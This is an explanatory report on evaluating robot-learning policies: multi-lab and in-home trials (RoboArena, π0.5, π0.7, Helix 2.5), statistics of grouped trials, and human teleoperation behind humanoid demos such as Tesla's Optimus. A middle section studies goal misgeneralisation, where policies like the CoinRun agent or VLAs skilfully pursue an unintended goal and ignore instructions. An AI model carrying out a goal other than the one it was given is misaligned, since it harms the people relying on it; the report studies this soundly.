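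## Trials in other laboratories and in unfamiliar homes

Nearly all the real-robot scores so far come from rooms that the developers arranged. Measuring the lab-to-field gap requires running a policy in places its developers did not prepare. Other laboratories can test the policy on their own robots with tasks they choose, or a team, usually the developers, can take the robot into homes it has never entered.

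### RoboArena: seven laboratories and no fixed tasks

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a test network of seven universities. Each uses the same set-up, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, a wrist camera and one or more movable cameras, all on a portable table. Researchers had used this set-up to record DROID, a large public dataset on which all seven policies in the study were trained.

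Evaluators choose what to test. For each comparison, an evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and sends only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction such as "put the tape in the drawer", and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in words. The next comparison can use a different room, table and task.

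Unlike LIBERO-Plus, RoboArena makes it hard to change one condition at a time, as Atreya and colleagues acknowledge. It can therefore show that a policy did badly, but usually not why. In return, its tests cover dozens of scenes and hundreds of instructions that the policies' developers could not prepare for.

### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn pairwise preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability score θ and assumes that

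P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A policy whose score is 1 higher than its opponent's should win about 73% of their comparisons. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable.

The model treats every comparison as if the task were the same. If a task is so easy that both policies nearly always finish it, the result gives little information about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each task belongs to one of several hidden difficulty groups, which the computer infers from the preferences alone. A policy completes a task in group t with probability

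q_t = σ(θ + ψ_t − τ_t)

where τ_t is the group's difficulty and ψ_t is the policy's particular strength or weakness in that group. Policy A beats policy B if A completes the task and B doesn't, so

P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t · q_A,t · (1 − q_B,t)

where ν_t is the share of comparisons that fall in group t. A further term allows for ties.

Suppose A has a score of 1, B has a score of 0, and neither has special strengths. On a task of medium difficulty (τ = 0.5), A succeeds 62% of the time and B 38%, so A alone succeeds in 39% of comparisons and B alone in 14%. On a very easy task (τ = −4), A succeeds 99% of the time and B 98%, and A alone succeeds in less than 2% of comparisons.

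To check the rankings, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task after each comparison. The 612 comparisons produced 4,284 runs across the seven policies, and the average progress scores from these runs gave a reference ranking. The pairwise ranking correlated almost perfectly with this reference (r = 0.98), while a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy correlated only moderately (r = 0.69). About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

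The check is biased toward RoboArena because the reference uses the same scenes and tasks as the pairwise comparisons and includes their runs. Even so, conventional testing, with 44 careful runs in a few settings, was a poor guide to which policy would do better across many laboratories.

### What the best policies could do

RoboArena reports progress, not success rates. Its best policy, π0-FAST-DROID (the π0-fast model fine-tuned on DROID), averaged at most about half of the available progress. A success rate can't be higher than average progress, because every full success scores 100 and no run scores below 0, so the best policy failed to finish roughly half of its tasks or more. Atreya and colleagues had selected only policies already known to work in new environments without further training.

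The evaluators saw few problems with viewpoint, lighting or background, which Atreya and colleagues call a primary strength of these policies. In LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, moving the camera caused large losses, probably because the LIBERO policies learned from one fixed camera position, whereas DROID's recordings come from many places with cameras in different positions. However, RoboArena did not vary the camera separately from other conditions, so its evidence is only an impression from many runs.

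The policies were much better at picking up objects and putting them into containers than at using tools, handling cloth or aligning parts precisely. According to a report that a language model compiled from the evaluators' comments, π0-FAST-DROID often froze after one failed attempt, or carried an object to the right place and never let go. The policy lost or tied most of its comparisons on wiping, erasing and stirring.

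Several people who worked on RoboArena had helped create DROID, so some of the test sites may have supplied training data. Every site also uses the same robot, so the results don't show what happens when the robot's body changes.

### The leaderboard since 2025

RoboArena now accepts policies from anyone, and a team earns one comparison of its own policy for each comparison it runs. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and the leaderboard now marks policies with few results.

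Unfinished evaluations can bias a policy's win rate if the missing ones are not random. If a policy wins half of its comparisons, and its developers complete all the wins but only half of the losses, its recorded win rate would rise from 50% to 67%. Blinding may not prevent this, because developers host their own policies and could see when their server is in use. It is not clear whether any team did so.

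The same post describes a leaderboard whose rankings were changing. Spirit, a VLA from a Chinese start-up, was competing for first place based on few results, and several world-action models, including DreamZero, were near the top. π0.5 had held its position better than older language models usually do, which the post attributes partly to its large amount of robot training data.

Small samples are a problem here too. *AnyRank* (2026), which studies how to rank policies with fewer trials, used 20 real runs per policy to predict the overall scores of seven RoboArena policies. The prediction looked good only because one policy, PG-Bin-DROID, was far worse than the rest. The 20 runs only weakly predicted the order of the other six, as did a video model that simulated 40 scenes.

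*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports much better results from a different video model. Across six policies from the leaderboard, with 90 matched sessions each, predicted and real success rates correlated at r = 0.983. But this model received the actions from each session and only had to predict their results, with GPT-5 judging success from the generated video. That is easier than supplying a policy with realistic images while it chooses its next move.

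The leaderboard can't show whether robots are improving in absolute terms. Evaluators choose their own tasks and tend to avoid ones that are trivial or hopeless for current policies, so the tasks probably get harder as the policies improve. A fixed set of tasks with a human reference avoids this problem. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 real-world tasks, lists the policies' scores beside those of people controlling the same robots. If people and policies both do badly on a task, the task or the hardware is probably at fault.

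### Early trials in homes

RoboArena's scenes were mostly in universities. Researchers at New York University had already taken robots into ordinary homes, and their results depended a lot on how "new" was defined.

Dobb-E, published in 2023, attempted 109 household tasks in 10 homes and succeeded 81% of the time. For each task, a person first spent about five minutes recording demonstrations in that home, and the team then fine-tuned the policy on them. The result therefore shows how quickly a robot can adapt to a home, but it doesn't measure how well the robot performs there without new demonstrations.

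OK-Robot, published in 2024, combined existing models for recognising objects, planning a route and grasping, and needed no demonstrations from the home. In 10 homes, it succeeded in 58.5% of attempts to move objects from one place to another, and in about 82% when the surroundings were tidier. Laboratory tests can easily leave out the clutter that caused this difference.

Robot Utility Models, also from 2024, trained a separate policy for each of five jobs, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag, on demonstrations from many different places. The policies succeeded in about 90% of attempts in 25 new environments, with a second model detecting failures and triggering retries. That rate is higher than most later results, but each policy could do only one short job.

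Meta held a competition in which a robot had to find a named object in a home and move it somewhere else. Roughly 60 teams entered the simulated round, according to the blog post on leaderboards, whose author ran the competition. The organisers briefly tested three entries in a real apartment that Meta had built for the purpose. The winner of both rounds was a conventionally engineered system, rather than a trained policy, and used a pretrained vision model to recognise objects.

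### π0.5 and the number of training homes

In April 2025, Black and colleagues used π0.5 to test whether data from more places reduces the performance loss in a new place. They trained versions of the model with mobile-robot recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, then ran them on household chores, such as clearing dishes into a sink, in rooms that were not in the training data. Most of the measured comparisons took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms, but the team also tested the final model in three real homes.

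Task progress rose with the number of training locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes. If the control is a fair standard, the 104-location model lost little or no performance in unfamiliar homes.

This result is some of the strongest evidence that the lab-to-field gap can shrink. But a policy that matches the control isn't necessarily reliable, because both models could fail often in the same rooms for reasons that local data doesn't fix. A few dozen runs in a handful of rooms also couldn't rule out a modest difference between them. The three real homes may have resembled the training homes, particularly if they were in the same area.

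The benefit may not come from the number of homes alone, because more locations can also mean more hours of recording. Black and colleagues also found that progress fell significantly when they left out either the recordings from fixed arms in many homes or the laboratory recordings from other robots. The results with 104 locations therefore depended on a great deal of other data too.

### π0.7 in six unfamiliar rooms

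In April 2026, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios was a sequence of three to six instructions for tidying, using furniture or cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor π0.6 did.

The score counts individual instructions, so it is higher than the share of whole jobs the robot finishes. If a robot carries out each instruction correctly 90% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it completes a sequence of three 73% of the time and a sequence of six 53% of the time. The comparison with older models shows that the newer model does better than they do in unfamiliar rooms, but not how much worse it does there than in familiar ones.

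Ai and colleagues do give an overall estimate for new tasks. They say π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks seen in training, but 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or tasks new to a particular robot. The seen and unseen tasks are not the same, however, so part of the gap may come from how difficult they are.

One unseen combination was putting a shirt into a bag with a single large arm, when all the recordings of that task came from a smaller two-armed robot. The large arm can't repeat the recorded movements, because the people controlling the smaller robot held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other. π0.7 used the large arm's longer reach to pick up the shirt and place it directly in the bag.

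Ai and colleagues' caveat about what counts as seen applies strongly to these figures. They call loading an air fryer an unseen task because they had no robot recordings of it, but similar appliances appeared in their human video and in outside datasets. They argue that the distinction matters little in practice, because a model that can recombine familiar skills is useful whether or not the task is truly new. This is reasonable for a buyer, but the success rate could be below 60% on a task with no related data.

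Some new tasks also needed help from a person. π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press or spin a desk fan without any recordings of those tasks. It needed no new demonstrations to cook a sweet potato either, but simply asking it to do so would not work, because the job has many stages and can last five minutes. A person had to give the instructions one at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the potato". When the team later trained a second network to give these instructions, the robot did about as well without the person.

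### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

The largest and strictest of these home tests took place in September 2026, when Figure ran its Helix 2.5 policy on humanoid robots in 30 rented homes. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

A version without pretraining on human behaviour succeeded only 8.3% or 9% of the time, depending on the press report. If it also had 420 trials, these figures would correspond to 35 and 38 successes, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

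The two versions ran the same kind of test, so the 47-point difference measures the value of the pretraining, not the loss between Figure's own rooms and the rented homes. Measuring that loss would require the same policy's success rate on the same tasks at the site where Figure collected its robot data.

### Why 420 trials in 30 homes are fewer than they seem

If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% margin around 56% would be about ±5 points. But the trials came in groups averaging 14 per home, and trials in the same home share its lighting, furniture and floor. If a drawer is too stiff for the robot, it is probably too stiff every time. The usual correction divides the number of trials n by a factor that depends on the average number per home, m:

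effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between homes. It is 0 if all homes are equally difficult and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. The table shows what different values of ρ would mean for Helix 2.5, including the typical spread (standard deviation) of success rates between homes.

| ρ | Spread between homes | Effective trials | 95% margin |
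|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 420 | ±5 points |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 255 | ±6 points |
| 0.2 | 22 points | 117 | ±9 points |
| 0.5 | 35 points | 56 | ±13 points |
| 1 | all or nothing | 30 | ±18 points |

Given the effect of clutter on OK-Robot, a spread of about 20 points between homes seems plausible. That would put the average success rate in similar homes between about 47% and 65%. Trials of the same task in different homes may also have similar results, which would widen the range. The advantage of pretraining would remain even if ρ were 1 for both versions, because the margin of error on the 47-point difference would be only about ±20 points.

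The formula also shows that adding homes raises the effective number of trials more than adding the same proportion of trials in the homes already used. With ρ = 0.2, doubling the trials in the same 30 homes would raise the effective number from 117 to only 131, while spreading the original 420 trials over 60 homes would raise it to 191. At the same ρ, a test in three homes, like the π0.5 test, can't provide the equivalent of more than 15 independent trials, however many the team runs.

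The homes also have to be a fair sample. A company that rents homes for a test may end up with places that are newer, emptier or easier for a large robot to enter than the average home, and correcting for grouped trials does not remove that bias.

### What the comparisons measure

The table lists the home trials by what each team counted and what it compared the result with.

| System | Places | What counted as a success | Result | Compared with |
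|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobb-E (2023) | 10 homes | A short task, after demonstrations in the home | 81% | – |
| OK-Robot (2024) | 10 homes | Moving one object | 58.5% | About 82% in tidier surroundings |
| Robot Utility Models (2024) | 25 new environments | One of five short jobs, with retries | About 90% | – |
| π0.5 (2025) | Mock rooms and 3 homes | Partial credit for each step | Close to the control | A model trained in the test homes |
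| π0.7 (2026) | 4 kitchens, 2 bedrooms | Each instruction | Well above older models | π0.5 and π0.6 |
| Helix 2.5 (2026) | 30 homes | The whole task, without safety interventions | 56% | About 9% without human-behaviour pretraining |

The lab-to-field gap is the difference between a policy's success rates on the same tasks at the training site and in a new home. None of these comparisons measures it directly, though the π0.5 control comes closest. The fall in success rates from 90% to 56% between 2024 and 2026 can't be read as a trend, because it came partly from longer tasks and stricter scoring.

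In all six cases, the people who built the system also ran the test and chose the tasks, the homes and when to publish. A developer knows which chores its robot handles well and can leave out the others without intending to mislead. This doesn't make the numbers false, and Figure's scoring rules were stricter than they needed to be. The same concern applies to simulated leaderboards. According to the blog post, NVIDIA's staff run all the evaluations for RoboLab's leaderboard, where NVIDIA's newest model recently took first place. RoboArena is the main exception, because strangers choose the tasks and don't know which policy they are judging, but it doesn't test in homes.

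### Whether varied data is closing the gap

The best evidence that the variety of training data matters, and not only the quantity, comes from Ai and colleagues. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The version without the varied data did much worse on short tasks that were not in its training data. The experiment tested variety of tasks, not of homes, and it used only a few tasks.

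In a laundry test, the team trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of its folding demonstrations. When each demonstration was labeled for speed and quality, π0.7 kept improving as weaker ones were added, but without the labels it could get worse.

Human video may be an easier way to collect varied data, because people can record themselves in far more homes than a company can visit with robots. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 residential units, to build a very large dataset for pretraining humanoids. It also reports that robots trained only on first-person human video could navigate cluttered real spaces. Navigation requires less precision than handling objects.

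Physical Intelligence found that the value of human video depends on the robot data a model was trained on first. In one test, the robot recordings showed how to put eggs into cartons, and only the human recordings showed how to sort them by colour. Skills began to transfer from people to robots only as the earlier robot data became more varied. Human and robot recordings produced very different patterns of activity inside models with little or no such pretraining. With larger and more varied pretraining, the patterns lined up, although the human recordings were the same. Human video may therefore not replace robot data, and may widen the lead of developers that already have a lot of it.

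These trials suggest that varied data has reduced the performance lost in unfamiliar rooms much more than the performance lost on unfamiliar tasks. π0.5 lost little in a new home compared with training on data from that home, and RoboArena's policies performed better in new laboratories than the LIBERO results would predict. π0.7's success rate still seems to fall by tens of percentage points on new tasks. Even in familiar conditions, the success rate depends heavily on how long the job is and how strictly it is scored. At Helix 2.5's rate of 56%, a household that asked for two chores a day would get both done on about one day in three.

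## Whether the robot could not do the task or did a different one

A success rate does not show why a trial failed. Suppose someone asks a robot to put the tomato sauce in a basket. The robot scores zero if it drops the jar, and also if it delivers the alphabet soup instead. The first is an incompetent failure, in which the robot tries to do what the person asked and cannot. The second is a wrong-goal failure, in which the robot skilfully does something else.

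A fumbled grasp usually stops the task, and anyone watching can see that something has gone wrong. A robot pursuing the wrong goal carries on to the end, and because each movement looks normal, the owner may notice only when the dinner plates are in the rubbish. Automatic retries fix many fumbled grasps, but they don't help here, because they are triggered by dropped objects or stalled arms and neither occurs. A fumble can still do more damage in a particular case, such as when a robot drops a kitchen knife instead of fetching the wrong tin of soup.

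### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction comes from reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The program earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Throughout training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward. The researchers called this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases in which a program's skills break down in unfamiliar levels.

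Most robot policies learn by imitation, without a reward, but demonstrations can leave the same ambiguity. Suppose people demonstrated only one task in each training scene. The images o then already reveal the instruction C, so the demonstrators' choice of movement a satisfies

π(a | o, C) = π(a | o)

and a network that ignores the instruction can score as well in training as one that reads it. Relying on a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere is called shortcut learning. Here, the shortcut is to recognise the scene and do whatever people always did there.

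### A test that separates the two

Experimenters can tell the two failures apart by keeping the scene the same, changing only the instruction, and recording which object the robot goes for and how well it handles that object.

| | Goes for the object in the instruction | Goes for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Skill kept | Success | Wrong-goal failure |
| Skill lost | Incompetent failure | Both at once |

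The scene must contain everything the new instruction mentions, and the robot must have shown elsewhere that it can carry out that instruction. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the robot never learned to pick up the object named.

When the instruction changes, experimenters also need to score both the old task and the new one. Two policies could both succeed at the new task in 0% of runs, while one completes the old task in 90% of those runs and the other never does. The new task's success rate alone would not show that the first policy is still doing the old task. Scoring only the old task is just as misleading, because a policy that ignores the instruction then looks robust.

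### Policies that take no notice of the instruction

In the LIBERO-Plus tests, Fei and colleagues reworded LIBERO's instructions, for instance by replacing an object's name with a common-sense description. Success fell by an average of 25 percentage points across the ten models, and only new backgrounds caused a smaller drop. The loss varied widely between models, with OpenVLA falling from 76.5% to 26.8% and OpenVLA-OFT only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

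A small loss under varied instructions could mean that a model understands them or that it hardly uses language at all. Fei and colleagues therefore gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success on LIBERO's object tasks stayed about the same, though it fell significantly on the suite of long tasks. They then changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", and changed the success criterion to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task, which is a wrong-goal failure.

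In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues changed the instruction in four ways but still measured success on the original task. ACT, a small policy without a large pretrained backbone, was barely affected by any of the changes, and a paraphrase changed its success by less than 1%. Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores the instruction. π0.5 was strongly affected, especially with two arms.

| Instruction given to two-armed π0.5 | Share of its original success lost |
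|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 63.6% |
| None | 72.2% |
| Instruction from a different task | 87.8% |
| Random English words | 91.2% |

ACT looks far more robust only because the benchmark counts doing the original task as a success. When its instruction came from a different task, ACT still did the original one about as often as before. The person giving the instruction would call that a wrong-goal failure.

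Part of π0.5's 87.8% loss may come from obedience, since a robot that abandons the old task when told to do so loses the points for it. The similar loss under random words suggests that confusion explains much of it. Obedience cannot explain the loss under paraphrases, because the meaning had not changed. However, these losses are relative to a low starting score of 12.6%. Morgan and colleagues also report a loss of 24.0% for the same paraphrases, which is probably in percentage points and leaves out the tasks with the lowest starting scores.

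*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces another benchmark, LIBERO-Gen. It finds that high-scoring models carry on as before when the meaning of a task changes ("spurious invariance to semantic changes") but fail when trivial details of their surroundings change. The best model, π0.5, scored 64.0% on a test of new spatial combinations and 21.2% on a test of new task combinations. Those scores don't show how often the robot could not do the task and how often it did a different one, but one of the two main failure modes in the analysis is a collapse of "action binding", presumably the link between an instruction and the right movement.

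### Asking a robot to break its habits

The best evidence on physical robots comes from Ai and colleagues, who asked π0.7 to do the reverse of what its training data showed. In their recordings of clearing a table, people always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In "Reverse Bussing", the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with this, and π0.7 did much better. The other reversed task was to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the team had only collected data of people moving food the other way.

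In the table-clearing task, the robot earned one point for each object in the requested place, so a robot that followed its habit perfectly would score 0 out of 12. In the fridge task, four of the six points were for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot that went through its usual motions could earn all four, or 67% progress, without moving the plate.

On the fridge task, π0.7 needed help from the network that draws the scene as it should look shortly afterwards. This network had learned from web images as well as robot recordings, and it could turn the unusual instruction into a suitable picture. The same policy did far better with the picture than with words alone, so some of its failures without the picture were probably failures to act on the instruction, not failures of skill. But a picture can also show how to grip a plate or where to put it down, which would help even a robot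 that had understood the words.

In another test, Ai and colleagues changed the wording of the instructions while keeping the movement almost the same. All three models could follow ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did significantly better than the older models with less direct ones such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". Picking up a spoon takes the same skill either way, so the older models' extra failures must have come mainly from difficulty understanding the instructions.

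### When the wrong object matches the words

A robot can also pick the wrong object because its policy used the instruction but misinterpreted it. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks based on the SIMPLER simulator, and ran each policy 72 times per task. They recorded whether the gripper came within 5 cm of the right object (which they call correct intention), whether it grasped the object and whether the robot finished the task. In their case studies, they also recorded whether the robot moved any other object.

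One task was to put a carton of orange juice on a plate. The researchers then placed an orange nearby without changing the instruction. The table compares two versions of π0 with Magma and SpatialVLA, two other VLAs. One version of π0 started from Physical Intelligence's released model, and the other's only robot training data was BridgeV2, the dataset on which INT-ACT's tasks are based.

| Model | Reached the juice, no orange | Reached the juice, orange present | Moved a wrong object, orange present | Finished the task, before and after |
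|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 88% | 1% | 78% | 31% to 0% |
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 65% | 13% | 74% | 31% to 4% |
| SpatialVLA | 100% | 0% | 50% | 13% to 0% |
| Magma | 100% | 25% | 50% | 29% to 8% |

Without the orange, the same policies had usually gone to the juice, so they were not replaying a fixed path. They were also responding to the instruction, because the object that distracted them shared a word with it.

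In a similar test, Fang and colleagues described a carrot in the instruction as a rabbit's favourite vegetable. With a toy rabbit on the table, the fine-tuned π0 moved a wrong object in 51% of runs. It did so in 3% of runs with the same description but no rabbit, and in none with the plain instruction and added distracting objects. PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is built, could work out what the description meant when asked directly. It made other mistakes, but its grasp of the description suggests that it had the knowledge and that training on robot actions weakened this knowledge or failed to connect it to movement.

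Fang and colleagues also trained a version of the fine-tuned π0 on paraphrased instructions. It still moved the wrong object in 63% of the runs with the orange, so more varied wording alone didn't solve the problem.

Rewording an instruction can also make a robot worse at carrying out the task. When the instruction described a spoon by its colour instead of naming it, the fine-tuned π0 still reached the spoon in 92% of runs, down from 96%, but grasped it in only 15%, down from 67%. The scene and the required movement were the same, so the words seem to have influenced how the gripper moved as well as where it went. A drop in success after rewording therefore does not prove that the robot misunderstood the request, and recording only success would not separate a misunderstood request from a failed grasp.

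### Pursuing a goal or ignoring an input

"Goal" may be too strong a word for a robot that picks up the soup regardless of its instructions. Langosco and colleagues faced the same problem with CoinRun. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a program's behaviour, one as an agent that chooses actions to earn some reward and one as a device that converts inputs into outputs. They use the term goal misgeneralisation only where the agent explanation fits better.

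It makes most sense to speak of a goal when the behaviour adapts. The CoinRun program crossed levels it had never seen and dealt with new obstacles on the way to the wrong place. A robot that found dishes anywhere on a table and carried them to their usual tub, against its instructions, would be similar. Describing the robot as pursuing the wrong goal is useful because it predicts that the robot will go around a chair to reach that tub.

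For the LIBERO models, the simpler explanation is that they ignore the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did the object tasks about as well without one, and Fei and colleagues concluded that the models rely on fixed links between images and movements. The large drops in success when the target object was moved also support this conclusion, since a policy aiming for the object should have reached for it in its new position.

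That evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because a policy could be trying to reach the soup and still be too clumsy to succeed when the soup is in a new position. The two explanations lead to different predictions if experimenters change the instruction and the scene together.

| The instruction names a new object, and the experimenter... | If the robot is after the old object | If it repeats a familiar movement |
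|---|---|---|
| moves the old object | The gripper follows it | The gripper goes to the old spot |
| puts another object in the old spot | The gripper ignores the replacement | The gripper closes on the replacement |
| takes the old object out of the gripper | The robot goes back for it | The robot carries on with an empty gripper |

Fei and colleagues moved the target and changed the instruction in separate experiments, so their results don't settle the question. A policy could also do some of both, tracking an object over a few centimetres and losing it beyond that. The older π0.5 and π0.6 are harder to classify, because their poor scores on the reversed tasks could come from a habit, confusion or poor handling. If they did follow the habit when clearing the table, it was probably tied to kinds of object, since dishes and rubbish rarely lie in the same places twice.

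Whether a policy repeats the same movement or tracks its usual target, the household ends up with the wrong object in the wrong place. A repeated movement tends to fail when someone moves the furniture, so the robot no longer completes even the wrong task. A policy that tracks its usual target would keep making the same mistake in a new kitchen. The obvious remedy for both is to record several different tasks in each scene, so that the policy can't infer the task from the images alone.

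### How the failures divide

INT-ACT allows a rough estimate. The table splits all of INT-ACT's runs by how far each policy got, and includes Octo Base, an older policy that is not built on a vision-language model.

| Model | Never reached the right object | Reached it, did not grasp it | Grasped it, did not finish | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 10.5% | 22.8% | 17.8% | 48.9% |
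| π0, fine-tuned | 15.5% | 30.1% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 14.6% | 38.9% | 24.9% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 30.4% | 28.3% | 19.8% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 58.5% | 27.4% | 11.7% | 2.4% |

The gripper never came near the right object in about a fifth of the failures for Magma and for each version of π0, and in about two-fifths for SpatialVLA. In the remaining failures, the robot reached the right object but could not pick it up or finish the task, which looks like a lack of skill.

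The split is approximate. A robot that never reaches the right object has not necessarily gone after another one, and Octo Base often moved nothing. Conversely, a gripper may pass within 5 cm of the right object on its way to a different one, and the table lists a robot that puts the right object in the wrong place as failing to finish.

The split also depends heavily on the test. On the four original SIMPLER tasks, the fine-tuned π0 failed to reach the right object in 1% of runs, or about 2% of its failures. When the instruction was a riddle and the scene contained distracting objects, it failed to reach the right object in 61% of runs, or 68% of its failures. Within one category, a single scene can account for nearly all of the effect. In five of the six tasks with added distractors and plain instructions, the gripper reached the right object in at least 97% of runs. The exception was the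 orange juice task.

With clear instructions and familiar scenes, most failures in these simulations happened because the robot could not do the task. When the instruction contradicted one of the robot's habits, or a nearby object matched the instruction's words, wrong-goal failures could make up the majority. These proportions may not hold for physical robots, particularly since a later study found that SIMPLER ranked policies poorly. Real-world success rates don't separate the two kinds of failure, so Helix 2.5's 56% in rented homes doesn't show how the other 44% divides between them.

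The proportions will probably also shift as robots improve. If better training halved the share of runs in which the fine-tuned π0 reached the right object and then failed, from 54% to 27%, and changed nothing else, its success rate would rise from 30% to 57%. The share of failures in which it never reached the right object would grow from 22% to 36%. Better handling would also make a robot that went for the wrong object more likely to complete the task with that object.

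## Human operators behind humanoid and home robots

If a person takes over whenever a robot gets stuck, the customer may never notice how often it fails. Suppose a robot finishes 56% of its chores alone, the rate Figure measured in rented homes, and a remote operator rescues 95% of the others. The customer sees about 98% of the chores done. With a robot that finishes 90% alone, the customer would see only slightly more, 99.5%, but the operator would step in on 10 chores out of 100 instead of 44. The robot's remaining shortfall then shows mainly in how much people help, and only slightly in the success rate.

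### Kinds of remote operation

People can be involved in four ways, which differ in who decides on the movements.

| Kind | What the person does | What the policy does | What the amount of help reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | Controls the arms and hands directly, often through a VR headset | Little, perhaps balance and walking | How good the hardware is, but not the policy |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches, and takes over when something goes wrong | Everything else | How often the policy fails |
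| Remote hints | Names the right object or the next step | Works out every movement | How often the policy misjudges what to do |
| Data collection only | Records demonstrations | Nothing yet | Nothing about present ability |

Driverless-car companies send their cars hints remotely, and a person gave π0.7 similar help by talking it through cooking a sweet potato. Tesla has collected data through teleoperation by workers in motion-capture suits and VR headsets, according to Fortune (2025).

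A robot that nobody is steering may be following fixed instructions rather than acting autonomously. The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which draws on an interview with the robotics expert Christian Hubicki, lists this pre-programmed movement as a separate kind of control. A company's denial of remote control therefore does not rule out a script, or vice versa.

### Three measures of help

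The usual measures are

share of time autonomous = 1 − hours of help / hours of operation

interventions per hour = times a person stepped in / hours of operation

robots per operator = robots in use / operators on duty

The first two can give different impressions of the same robot. A robot that needs one six-minute rescue an hour and a robot that needs twelve 30-second corrections an hour are both autonomous 90% of the time. But if the operator needs a minute to study the room before each intervention, the first robot takes up seven minutes of the operator's hour and the second 18, so one operator could serve at most eight robots of the first kind or three of the second.

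The share of time a robot is autonomous also depends on which hours a company counts. A robot that works for two hours, stands idle for eight and needs 12 minutes of help is autonomous for 90% of its working time but 98% of the ten hours. The number of robots per operator is harder to inflate in this way because it includes the time people spend watching. If one person must watch each robot constantly, the ratio is 1 even if that person never intervenes.

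### How many robots one operator can serve

If a robot needs an operator's help for six minutes of every hour, one operator can serve at most 60/6 = 10 robots, and only if each request arrives just as the previous one ends.

Real requests overlap. A simple model assumes that each robot runs for a random time averaging 54 minutes, needs help for a random time averaging six, and waits if the operator is busy. With N robots, the probability that n of them are waiting or receiving help is proportional to

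N! / (N − n)! × (6/54)^n

which gives these results for one operator.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait per request | Robot time lost to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1.3 minutes | 2% |
| 5 | 48% | 3.1 minutes | 5% |
| 7 | 64% | 5.8 minutes | 9% |
| 10 | 83% | 12.1 minutes | 17% |

With ten robots, the average wait is twice as long as the help itself. Sharing operators across a larger fleet shortens the wait. If two operators shared ten robots, each robot would wait about 1.2 minutes, compared with 3.1 minutes if each operator looked after five. The acceptable wait depends on the job. A robot can stop for several minutes while folding towels, but probably not while holding a door open for someone.

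### Tesla's Optimus

In October 2024, Tesla showed prototypes of its humanoid robot Optimus at an event near Los Angeles called "We, Robot". The robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, according to an excerpt of its report in Telecom Live's *Tesla’s optimus bots remotely operated by humans at recent cybercab event*. They said the robots used AI to walk, without external control.

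Tesla did not advertise the operators' role, although at least one robot said it was "assisted by a human" and "not yet fully autonomous", Fortune reports.

Professional investors disagreed about what they had seen, which suggests that watching a robot for an evening doesn't reveal who is controlling it. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management wrote that he had been "fooled", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), while another investor, Nancy Tengler, said Optimus "looked remarkably human". Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told CNBC that he believed people were helping the robots and that he saw no "significant progress", according to Xataka On.

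Tesla's later claims about Optimus have mostly come as statements, sometimes with a video. In October 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said the movements in a clip of the robot practising martial arts were "AI, not tele-operated". In July 2026, the company said Optimus would be the first humanoid to learn to work without programming, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). Neither claim included an intervention rate.

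In October 2026, Tesla told shareholders that production of its Optimus robot had begun on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California. The first robots will go to an internal programme that collects training data before any are put to work in Tesla's factories. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that the company had not given a production count or a price.

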